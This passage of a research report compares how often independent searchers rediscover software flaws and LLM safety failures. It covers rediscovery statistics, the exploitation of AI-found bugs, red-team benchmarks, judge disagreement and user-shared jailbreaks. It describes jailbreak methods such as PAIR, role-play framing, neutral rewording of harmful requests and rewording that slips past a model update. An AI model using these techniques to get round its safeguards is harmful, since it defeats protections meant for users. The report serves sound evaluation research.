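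Herr and colleagues count two parties as independent even if both used the same testing program, reasoning that attackers can use it too. That seems right for predicting what attackers will find, but it also means that a rediscovery rate can change suddenly when a new tool becomes popular.

### When the second discovery comes

Atefi and colleagues looked at how the chance of rediscovery changes over time. For each day after the first report, they calculated the share of unrepaired flaws that received a second report that day. They left out repaired flaws because few people report those again, and 20% of flaws were fixed within five days. In both browsers, the daily chance was highest at the start, dropped quickly, and then stayed low for a long time.

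This pattern can arise even if no individual flaw becomes harder to find. Suppose that 10% of flaws are easy to find, each with a constant 10% chance of rediscovery per day, and the other 90% are hard, with a constant daily chance of 0.05%. On the first day, about 1% of all flaws are rediscovered. After a month, most of the easy ones have been rediscovered, and the average daily chance for the remaining flaws is about 0.1%, a tenth of its starting value.

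Atefi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which people quickly find a limited pool of flaws while others may stay hidden for a long time. They also considered whether bounty hunters hold back flaws found in development releases until after the stable release, when they might earn more, but the two companies' reward rules did not support this.

In other records, second reports also cluster soon after the first, though not always within days. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. For Chrome, the first week had the largest share, and only 10 of the 195 second reports came after more than six months. Android's second reports came more slowly, with only 20 of 77 in the same month as the first. Herr and colleagues suggest that people may have seen reports in Chrome's bug database, which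 is more open than Android's, and looked for similar flaws.

Speed of repair therefore matters most in the first weeks, when someone else may already have found an easy flaw. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for a year is less likely to turn up in any given week, as long as people keep searching in the same way. A change in focus can expose many flaws quickly. Ozment describes how researchers began searching the parts of graphics libraries that process image files in 2004 and published 22 flaws there between August and October. New classes of flaw and shared tools can also make previously obscure flaws easy for many people to find at once.

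### The same AI tools in many hands

Many people can now use language models to search code for flaws in much the same way. In April 2026, maintainers of open-source software began discussing the consequences on oss-security, a public mailing list. They were particularly concerned about embargoes, the periods when a finder and the maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

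Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, were receiving duplicate reports from different groups within a few days. The Linux news site LWN described the same development in *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* and suggested that coordinated disclosure might come to an end.

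Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a note quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The duplicate reports had helped make the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable.

These are first-hand accounts from people who read the reports, but none gives a rate. Heartbleed had two finders within days in 2014, and many Chrome duplicates arrived in the first week, so a gap of a few days is not new, though it may have become more common. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, came closest to giving a number when he wrote in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were being reported more than once. That would be well above the 12.7% of Herr and colleagues, but it is one maintainer's impression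 of one project. Bagnall added that the invalid reports seemed to be "all invalid in their own ways". If so, finders agree more on real flaws than on false alarms, and a count that mixes the two will understate the overlap on real flaws.

Other projects have counted reports rather than duplicates. ISC maintains BIND, software that helps computers find internet addresses. Its *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) puts the flow of reports at more than ten times the historic level. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIND's developers had assessed 130 outside reports by late May and that fewer than 10% described valid security flaws. An increase in reports does not by itself show that researchers are finding the same flaws.

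More searchers would produce more duplicates even if their methods did not become more alike. Suppose each outsider has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw before the maker fixes it. With 100 outsiders working separately, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10%. With 1,000, it is about 63%. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so the average rate would rise less steeply, but a tenfold increase in searching could account for much of what the maintainers describe. Isolating the effect of shared tools would require comparing two groups of equal size, one in which everyone used the same model and one in which people used different models.

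Not everyone on the list agreed that duplicates had become common. ROI AI (2026), a company that had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, a large project that makes software for running cloud services, wrote in May that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. In a later message, it accused people of "overclaiming". A manager of OpenStack's security reports had started the discussion, but ROI AI said this manager had not called any of its reports invalid or duplicate.

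The company heard of no duplicates among its 12 reports to OpenStack, which casts some doubt on a very high rate of duplication. If a third of OpenStack's flaws had a second finder, as Bagnall estimates for Samba, the chance of seeing no duplicates would be less than 1%. At the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues measured, it would be about 20%, so the company's experience fits this older rate reasonably well. This assumes that OpenStack would have told the company about any duplicates, which an overloaded team may not have done. The two projects may also differ, and so may the tools. Far more people could probably find a flaw that a cheap model finds in one pass than one that takes an expensive search.

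Maintainers can also use these tools. ISC searches BIND with language models, and by late May its developers still had about 500 internal findings and 20 outside reports to assess. If the internal findings are valid about as often as the outside reports, fewer than 50 of them are real security flaws. If an outsider finds and exploits one of those flaws before the developers assess it, the internal search will already have found it.

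## Whether defenders find the software flaws that attackers use

Rediscovery rates mostly measure how often well-meaning researchers find the same flaws, because attackers don't report the flaws they find. A comparison with attackers has to start from flaws they were caught using, so it leaves out every attack that nobody noticed.

### Sorting the browser reports

Atefi and colleagues made such a comparison with the browser data from their rediscovery study. They had 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, filed between September 2008 and September 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox, filed from January 2012 onwards. They had to decide whether each report came from the browser's maker or from an outsider.

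For Chromium, the researchers first classified reports by the reporter's email address. They counted Google and Chromium addresses as internal, along with Google's automatic testing system. Some addresses were misleading. One Gmail address apparently belonged to a member of Chrome's security team, and one reporter with a Chromium address had left Google and was collecting bounties as an outsider. Google's staff and tools also filed reports that outsiders had sent in privately. The researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "thanks to" and checked Chrome's release notes to identify who had actually found each flaw.

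For Firefox, they used labels that mark outside reports and bounty claims, then corrected about 650 reports that looked internal but came from outsiders. These made up more than a third of the final outside total, so relying on the labels alone would have overstated the internal team's share. The final counts were 13,137 internal and 12,221 outside reports for Chromium, and 4,229 internal and 1,837 outside reports for Firefox.

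To find the flaws that attackers had used, Atefi and colleagues started with a catalogue of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They then searched the comments on each report for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" (used in a real attack) and checked the matches by hand. They found 37 exploited flaws in Chromium, about one for every 700 reports, and 18 in Firefox.

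| | Internal reports | Outside reports | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium: share in stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Firefox: share in stable releases | 45.9% | about 58% | 88.9% |
| Chromium: most common weakness | Memory bounds error | Expired pointer | Memory bounds error |
| Firefox: most common weakness | Memory bounds error | Memory bounds error | Memory bounds error |
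| Chromium: most common component | Blink | Blink | Blink |
| Firefox: most common component | JavaScript compiler | Page structure (DOM) | XPConnect |

A memory bounds error lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a task. An expired pointer makes a program use memory it has already released. Blink is the part of Chromium that turns a web page's code into what the user sees.

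### Internal teams and outsiders

The two groups reported different mixes of flaws in both browsers. Atefi and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. They found significant differences in release channel, severity, type of weakness, component and programming language. With thousands of reports from each group, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance.

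Half of the internal Chromium reports concerned stable releases, compared with nearly four fifths of the outside reports. This gap may also explain part of the difference in the weaknesses each group reported. Memory bounds errors made up 32.5% of all internal reports, while expired pointers were the most common weakness in outside reports. When Atefi and colleagues looked only at stable releases, memory bounds errors were the most common weakness for both groups, although the full distributions still differed significantly.

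They conclude that bounty programmes complement internal teams, and the evidence supports this for the types of flaw each finds. But attackers would not necessarily use a flaw that only outsiders report.

### Outsiders and attackers

All of the exploited Chromium flaws were in stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the flaws outsiders reported. For Firefox, the figures were 88.9% and about 58%. The exploited flaws also tended to be more severe. In Chromium, 71.4% were rated high, compared with 45.3% of outside reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were rated critical, the top rating, compared with 25.8%. In each comparison, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time or less.

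The difference in release channel is unsurprising, because an attacker gains little from a flaw in a version that mainly testers use. Flaws that the company fixes in a development release never reach the stable one, so the difference also doesn't show that internal teams search in the wrong place. Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes should pay outsiders to look harder at development releases, even though almost all the known attacks were on stable ones.

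Firefox's XPConnect, which connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code, had the most exploited flaws but appeared relatively rarely in outside reports. Attackers may have known something about XPConnect that bounty hunters overlooked. However, each of the 18 exploited flaws is 5.6% of the total, so two or three could make a component look prominent, and one group of attackers might have found those few with the same technique.

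Atefi and colleagues could not test whether exploited flaws differed from flaws reported by outsiders in component or type of weakness, because some categories had no cases. When they compared exploited flaws with all other reported flaws, the affected components differed significantly in both browsers, though such tests are unreliable when most categories contain only a case or two. They found no significant difference in types of weakness.

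### What 37 and 18 cases can support

Samples this small can show a large difference in a simple property. Sixteen of the 18 exploited Firefox flaws were in stable releases, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 65% to 99%. The corresponding share for outside reports is below that range.

The 18 exploited flaws are much less useful for comparing many types of weakness. Suppose that 15% of Firefox's flaws are of a certain type and that attackers have no preference for it. By luck alone, that type would account for at least five of the 18 exploited flaws (28%) about one time in eight. A real preference of that size would be hard to tell from luck, so finding no significant difference does not show that attackers and defenders look for the same weaknesses. Atefi and colleagues warn that their results on exploited flaws may not generalise.

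Another limitation, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the study compares kinds of flaw and not individual flaws. An internal team and a group of attackers could each find 40 memory bounds errors in Blink without finding any of the same ones. Atefi and colleagues also compared exploited flaws with outside reports and with all other reports, but not with internal reports alone. Calculating an internal team's recall would require knowing how many of the 55 exploited flaws it had found before attackers used them.

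### Flaws found with AI

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives more recent figures for software in general. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws and attacks, combined his own record of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The combined list had 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

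This figure is the share of the finders' discoveries that attackers also used, which is a form of precision. It is close to VulnCheck's general ratio of 1.4%, which led Garrity to conclude that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers. But with only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws could be anywhere from half as likely to 1.5 times as likely as others to be exploited.

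VulnCheck calculates the general ratio by dividing the number of flaws first seen in attacks during a half-year by the number published in the same half-year. Some of the exploited flaws were published much earlier, since attacks often begin months or years after publication. The ratio can therefore fall simply because more flaws are published. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws first seen in attacks rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%.

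Publication can also lead attackers to use the flaws that defenders find. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, within 24 hours of the flaws' entry in the public list.

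Attackers who act this quickly after publication have probably read about the flaw and might never have found it alone. If some of Garrity's 14 cases arose this way, 1.3% is too high as a measure of how often AI tools and attackers independently find the same flaws. It could also be too low, because patches protect the users who install them and some attacks are discovered late or never.

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) uses the point about patches to defend AI tools, arguing that attackers never reach a flaw the maker has found and fixed. As in the tax chatbot example, fixing flaws can make a successful search look unsuccessful.

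By 2 November 2026, however, software maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 AI findings that Anthropic (2026) had reported to them.

### From precision to a rough guess at recall

VulnCheck recorded first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Dividing the 14 AI-found flaws by 495 gives 2.8%, which looks like recall because the denominator is now the flaws attackers used. But the result depends heavily on how many flaws the AI tools found in total:

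$$\frac{14}{495} = \frac{14}{1061} \times \frac{1061}{495} \approx 2.8\%$$

VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4% implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in that half-year. The 1,061 AI-found flaws are about 3% of that total, and AI-found flaws also make up about 3% of the exploited flaws. If AI had been credited with half of all published flaws, and attackers had exploited those at the same rate as the rest, its share of exploited flaws would have been about 50%. That share mainly reflects how many flaws were found with AI's help in early 2026, and is weak evidence about how well any particular tool finds the flaws attackers want.

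The numerator and denominator also cover different periods. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to find software flaws, began in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Yet the 495 include flaws that attackers first used in January. They also include flaws published before these programmes existed, which the programmes could not have been the first to find.

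The tools also did not search everything that attackers did. A third of the 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, largely add-ons for WordPress. An AI programme that never examined those add-ons would have missed every flaw in them, even if it searched operating systems well. A fair estimate of recall would count only exploited flaws in products that the tool had searched.

A better measure of whether defenders find flaws before attackers do would also separate attacks that began before a flaw was published from those that began afterward. Garrity found evidence that 23.43% of the 495 flaws, or about 116, were exploited on or before the day they were published. Attackers probably did not learn of most of these flaws from their public entries. Those 116 would be a better starting point, though a fix or an informal announcement may have come out before the official entry.

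### A newer count and a shorter list

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers two more months. Markovic reports that the group recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025. The 141 were 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those months, about a sixth of VulnCheck's ratio.

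Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation accepts as evidence. In VulnCheck's data, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. VulnCheck also runs decoys, real vulnerable machines put online to record attacks. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue, so a researcher who relied on the catalogue would have missed about four fifths of them. Atefi and colleagues started from the same catalogue, but they added cases from the browser records, and the catalogue may cover well-known browsers better.

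Google's group also found that half of the flaws it judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk, compared with 28% of other flaws. Only about 3% of each group was rated above medium, so the likely AI discoveries were more serious mainly because fewer of them were rated below medium.

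The group thinks this is largely because research programmes direct the tools at infrastructure and sensitive access controls. Defenders can apparently steer a search towards the kinds of flaw attackers value. VulnCheck's exploitation figures don't yet show that doing so finds more of the flaws attackers actually use, but they cover too few cases to rule it out.

The public record also omits some AI discoveries. Its entries have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry. The figures of 1,061 and 14 could both be too low, because internal teams at those companies may find flaws that never appear on a public list.

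### Variants of flaws that defenders already knew

Defenders may find a weakness without closing every way to exploit it. Google researchers have measured how often attackers take advantage of this by checking whether zero-days detected in attacks are closely related to earlier flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that a quarter of those detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched.

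Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) classifies 17 of the 41 zero-days it counted for all of 2022, or 41%, as variants of "previously public" flaws. That category is slightly broader than patched flaws, but most of the paper's examples involve an earlier fix. Software makers often block only the route shown in the report they received, so an attacker can reach the same weakness by another route. Sometimes a later change undoes the fix. Developers of Apple's WebKit browser engine fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022.

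Defenders had missed all 41 flaws, since a zero-day is by definition unknown to the maker, but they had some knowledge of the underlying weakness in 17 cases. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so attackers may have been the first to reveal those weaknesses. In the other nine, or 22% of the 41, the earlier flaw was not on Google's record as an exploited zero-day.

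For at least two of those nine, testing had already found a related bug. A fuzzer crashed part of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed the crash in 2021, but attackers exploited a related flaw the following year. In WebKit, a failed test revealed a related bug in 2016, six years before the attack. In both cases, a closer look at the cause of the earlier bug might have prevented the later attack.

Worse repairs could explain the rise from 25% to 41%, but Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at recognising variants or detecting attacks that use them.

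Sometimes defenders and attackers find the same flaw. Man Yue Mo, a researcher at GitHub, reported a flaw in the software for a common phone graphics chip to Google's Android team in July 2022. The team labelled it "Won't Fix" because it considered the problem specific to certain devices, and referred it to ARM, the chip's designer. ARM released a fix in October, and Google found attackers using the flaw in November. Android did not include the fix until April 2023. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from ARM's fix, but a defender had reported it four months before anyone detected the attack.

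Google says that different people independently found the same flaw more often in 2022, though it could not measure the rate. It based this on shared credits for reported flaws, cases where two attackers' exploits used the same zero-day, and conversations with researchers.

### The SQLite case

In July 2025, Google reported that its AI agent, Big Sleep, had found a flaw (CVE-2025-6965) in SQLite, a small open-source database built into many programs. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, describes the flaw as "known only to threat actors" and believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

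Walker says that Big Sleep worked "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence". A Google spokesperson explains in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand while the attackers prepared to attack.

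This result was useful because SQLite's developers could fix the flaw before an attack. But it doesn't count as independent rediscovery, because the defenders used the attackers' traces to decide where to look. Google declined to say what the clues were, so outsiders cannot judge how much they narrowed the search. A test of Big Sleep's recall would have it search SQLite without clues and check whether it found the flaw the attackers were preparing to use.

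## How laboratory test prompts compare with real traffic

Researchers can compare the prompts in language model safety tests with the prompts people send to chatbots, but they have no record of exploited failures as complete as CISA's catalogue of software flaws. Developers keep most of their test prompts confidential, so these comparisons use public collections, mainly AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (400). The results apply to an internal red team only if it chooses its prompts in a similar way.

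### The choices behind a test set

People who build a test set usually start from someone else's list of harms. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks, only four proposed a new one, and 19 used none. The papers reused AdvBench more than any other dataset, so a harm it leaves out may go untested in many studies.

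The people who write the attacks also have much in common. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories. Academics made 39 on their own and 34 with companies, companies made 19 on their own, and open-source communities made 15. All 22 people they interviewed had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Such a group may not think of the requests that a fraudster or a distressed teenager would make.

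Experience with jailbreaks can further narrow the range of prompts that testers try. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment in which 41 of the expert participants (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. Novices imitated them too, but some came up with similar strategies on their own. Expert testers' prompts may therefore resemble those of attackers who copy published jailbreaks more than those of attackers who invent new ones. The novices' reinventions suggest that some techniques are easy for almost anyone to find.

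A test set of single requests cannot include attacks that develop over several attempts, yet most of the interviewees had studied only single requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured the effect of allowing more attempts. They used PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model rewrites a request after seeing the target model's response. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the most successful version of PAIR worked on 24% of 100 HarmBench requests with one round and 69% with three.

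Outsiders can also take as long as they like, while testers may have only a few hours. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack an Italian language model for two hours each. The students could try ready-made triggers from earlier research, but they had too little time and computing power to search for new ones automatically. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied forums and websites where people share prompts, and found one account that had refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

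A test can use either a fixed list of prompts or an attacker who adapts. A fixed list is easy to repeat on the next model, but the prompts don't change based on the model's responses. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that these attempts depend on one another, so a hundred attempts by one expert count as one trial.

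One such trial can still provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In a hypothetical example of Kaur's, an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. If a dangerous model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence.

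If a campaign succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, its high attack success rate would not help developers tell the two apart. Kaur therefore wants developers to try each attack on a model known to be dangerous and estimate how often it also succeeds against acceptable models.

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rates also depend on who or what judges the answers. Wan and colleagues tested this with eight automatic judges from the papers they had reviewed. They applied one type of attack to all 520 AdvBench requests on two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and gave each judge the same 1,040 answers. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

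Two of the judges differed on which model was safer. HarmBench's classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged answers in which Llama-3 refused to help with bombs or other weapons, apparently because the refusals mentioned them.

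Some of the judges' disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others dismissed it as parody. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When one judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

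All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes, which are the answers that matter most to a red team. One person assigned these labels by hand, so they are a reference point and may contain errors.

A judge's errors directly affect recall, because a red team cannot fix a failure that its judge has scored as a refusal. They also make it hard to compare results from different teams. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

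Even with one judge and one model, a single success rate can understate what an attack can do. Maple and colleagues tried all three sets of instructions that PAIR provides for the attacking model. The best set succeeded on 69% of the requests to Mistral-7B, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A team that used only the best set would have missed 19 of the 100 requests, and someone using the same tool with the other sets could have succeeded on those 19.

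The gap was at least as wide for an attack that hides requests in an invented code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings of the attack on three models.

| Model | Average setting | Best setting | All 36 settings together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

Part of this gain probably comes from trying more often, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The three versions of PAIR also tended to succeed on the same requests. Together they succeeded on 88% of the requests to Mistral-7B, compared with about 93% if their successes had been independent. Some requests were apparently hard for all three, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. These were small models, and larger ones with safety classifiers may respond differently.

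### The distance from ordinary conversations

Kaur measured how closely prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. The first counts words and gives more weight to those that few other prompts contain. The second uses a small neural network that gives similar numbers to prompts with similar meanings, even if they share few words. Comparing two prompts' lists gives a similarity score, which is close to 0 if the prompts have almost nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

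| Prompts compared | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, benchmark prompts resemble each other more than three times as much as they resemble real queries. A gap is unsurprising, since recipe questions would also resemble each other more than they resembled general conversation. The result confirms that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of prompts, but it doesn't show that this is the wrong range to cover.

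The main limitation, which Kaur acknowledges, is that LMSYS-Chat-1M records ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,873 disguised harmful requests in the ordinary chat logs of LMSYS-Chat-1M. At that rate, Kaur's sample would contain about 70, too few to have much effect on the averages. As a first step, researchers could compare the benchmarks with the 7,873 requests alone, although the filters that found them will have missed others.

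Two more of Kaur's measures, which compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, put AdvBench about as far from HarmBench as either is from the real queries. If these measures capture differences that affect how models respond, a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on the other. But they may mostly reflect topic and style, which need not determine whether a model refuses.

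Both benchmarks consist mainly of plain requests, which researchers often disguise in a separate step, as Maple and colleagues did with PAIR. Kaur's distances therefore describe the requests testers start from, not the finished attacks.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the wording of those requests. Many name a crime outright, and a phrase about how to avoid getting caught is common. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, argue that even unskilled bad actors rarely write this way. They base this on earlier literature, not on a sample of real attacks. But some users evidently do ask openly, since Jiang and colleagues had to remove plainly worded harmful requests from real chat logs before they could study the disguised ones.

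The overt wording of AdvBench requests seems to make models look safer than they are. When Golchin and Wetter replaced it with neutral language but kept the harmful aim, ten models that had refused nearly all the original requests complied with most of the reworded versions. A model may therefore have learned to refuse certain words more reliably than the underlying request.

Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of the requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to at least one other. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with 84% in HarmBench and nearly 94% in a sample of school mathematics problems as large as AdvBench. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near copies, so AdvBench's 520 prompts provide less evidence than 520 distinct requests would.

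### What a clean result can rule out

Kaur calculates what a tester may conclude if a model gives no harmful answer to any of AdvBench's 520 prompts. If each prompt had an independent probability *p* of producing one, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>520</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{520} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.57\%$$

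Passing all 520 prompts suggests that a model fails on fewer than about one in 174 prompts of the kind in the test. If the true failure rate were 1%, 299 prompts would be enough to reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. The test is weak for rare failures. At a true rate of one in 1,000, a model would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

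Near-duplicate prompts weaken the result further. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25, and answers within a family are slightly correlated. A test of 520 such prompts gives only about as much information as 150 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published results.

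The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, however long the test is. Kaur argues that harm could be concentrated in a kind of prompt that is common in use but almost absent from the test. For example, a chatbot might refuse every request for weapons advice in English but grant every such request in Portuguese, and an English test of any length would miss this. To extend the result to other prompts, testers need separate evidence that the model treats them like the tested ones.

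This makes it hard to infer high recall from a clean test. An internal team can fix every failure its own prompts reveal, rerun those prompts and get a perfect score without fixing the failures outsiders would find. The 0.57% limit would not be valid even for the old prompts, because the team used them to guide its repairs.

Published results often lack the details needed for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact figures for both failures and tests. That result was four harmful cases among 328 prompts for Anthropic's older model Claude 2. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and counted prompts rather than answers. Users receive answers, and the published figures can't be used to calculate what share of the answers were harmful.

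### What users tried

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times as long as the other prompts, and often combined several techniques, such as inventing a character for the model to play and claiming special authority over the model.

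Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% shared only one, but 28 accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. Successful prompts spread across several sites, and other people changed and reposted them. A laboratory list is written once by a few people, so its attacks aren't selected and improved in this way.

Shen and colleagues also found that rewording jailbreaks could get around a fix. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time, but slightly reworded versions of the most effective ones worked much better than the originals. Testers who reran only the original prompts would have overestimated how well the update worked.

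Public collections also have gaps. Members of some Discord groups asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid notice. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. A developer that watches only public sites would have learned of it months late, and collections like this one must miss any prompts that stayed private.

The label "jailbreak" also covers different things. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-sorted the prompts from this collection by hand and with keyword searches. Only about a third of the 2,674 they examined were universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work with any request. More than 1,000 were long role-play scenarios, often written to obtain sexual content. They left these out because they wanted only universal jailbreaks, but someone studying what users want from a jailbreak would have kept them.

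Jiang and colleagues looked for attacks in chat logs from people who wanted something from the model and had not been told to test it. They took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections, kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly trained model, and asked GPT-4 to list the tactics in each. They did the same with prompts from other sources.

| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
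|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Shared "Do Anything Now" templates | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP, an automated attack | 398 | 149 | 4.7 |
| PAP, an automated attack | 398 | 118 | 3.9 |
| HH-RLHF, a safety training set | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The gap between 5,688 tactics and 162 partly reflects sample size, because the chat logs supplied about 40 times as many prompts. The 666 shared templates allow a fairer comparison with PAIR's 400 prompts, and they contained about three times as many distinct tactics. People also used more tactics per prompt than the automated attacks did, and that measure does not depend on sample size in the same way. All these counts depend on how GPT-4 described the tactics and how finely the researchers grouped them.

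Earlier research had not systematically recorded some of the tactics in the logs, such as disguising harm as humour and blaming the model for not complying. Jiang and colleagues built an automated attacker that combined tactics from the logs. It was hardly better than PAIR at getting one success against GPT-4 (79.9% compared with 78.6%), but it scored 60.1% to PAIR's 44.9% on a measure that averages the success rates for finding one to five different successful attacks within 30 attempts. Most of the benefit of learning from users would therefore not have shown up in an ordinary attack success rate.

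### Popular techniques and rare ones

Testers and users seem to favour the same broad technique. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that the most common type of jailbreak in their collection was pretence, in which the prompt places the model in an invented situation. The students in Rome also used role-play, impersonation or a fictional setting in 696 (51%) of their 1,364 conversations with the model.

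The students' attacks succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%. Many conversations combined several techniques, so the categories in the table overlap.

| Kind of attack | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role-play, impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
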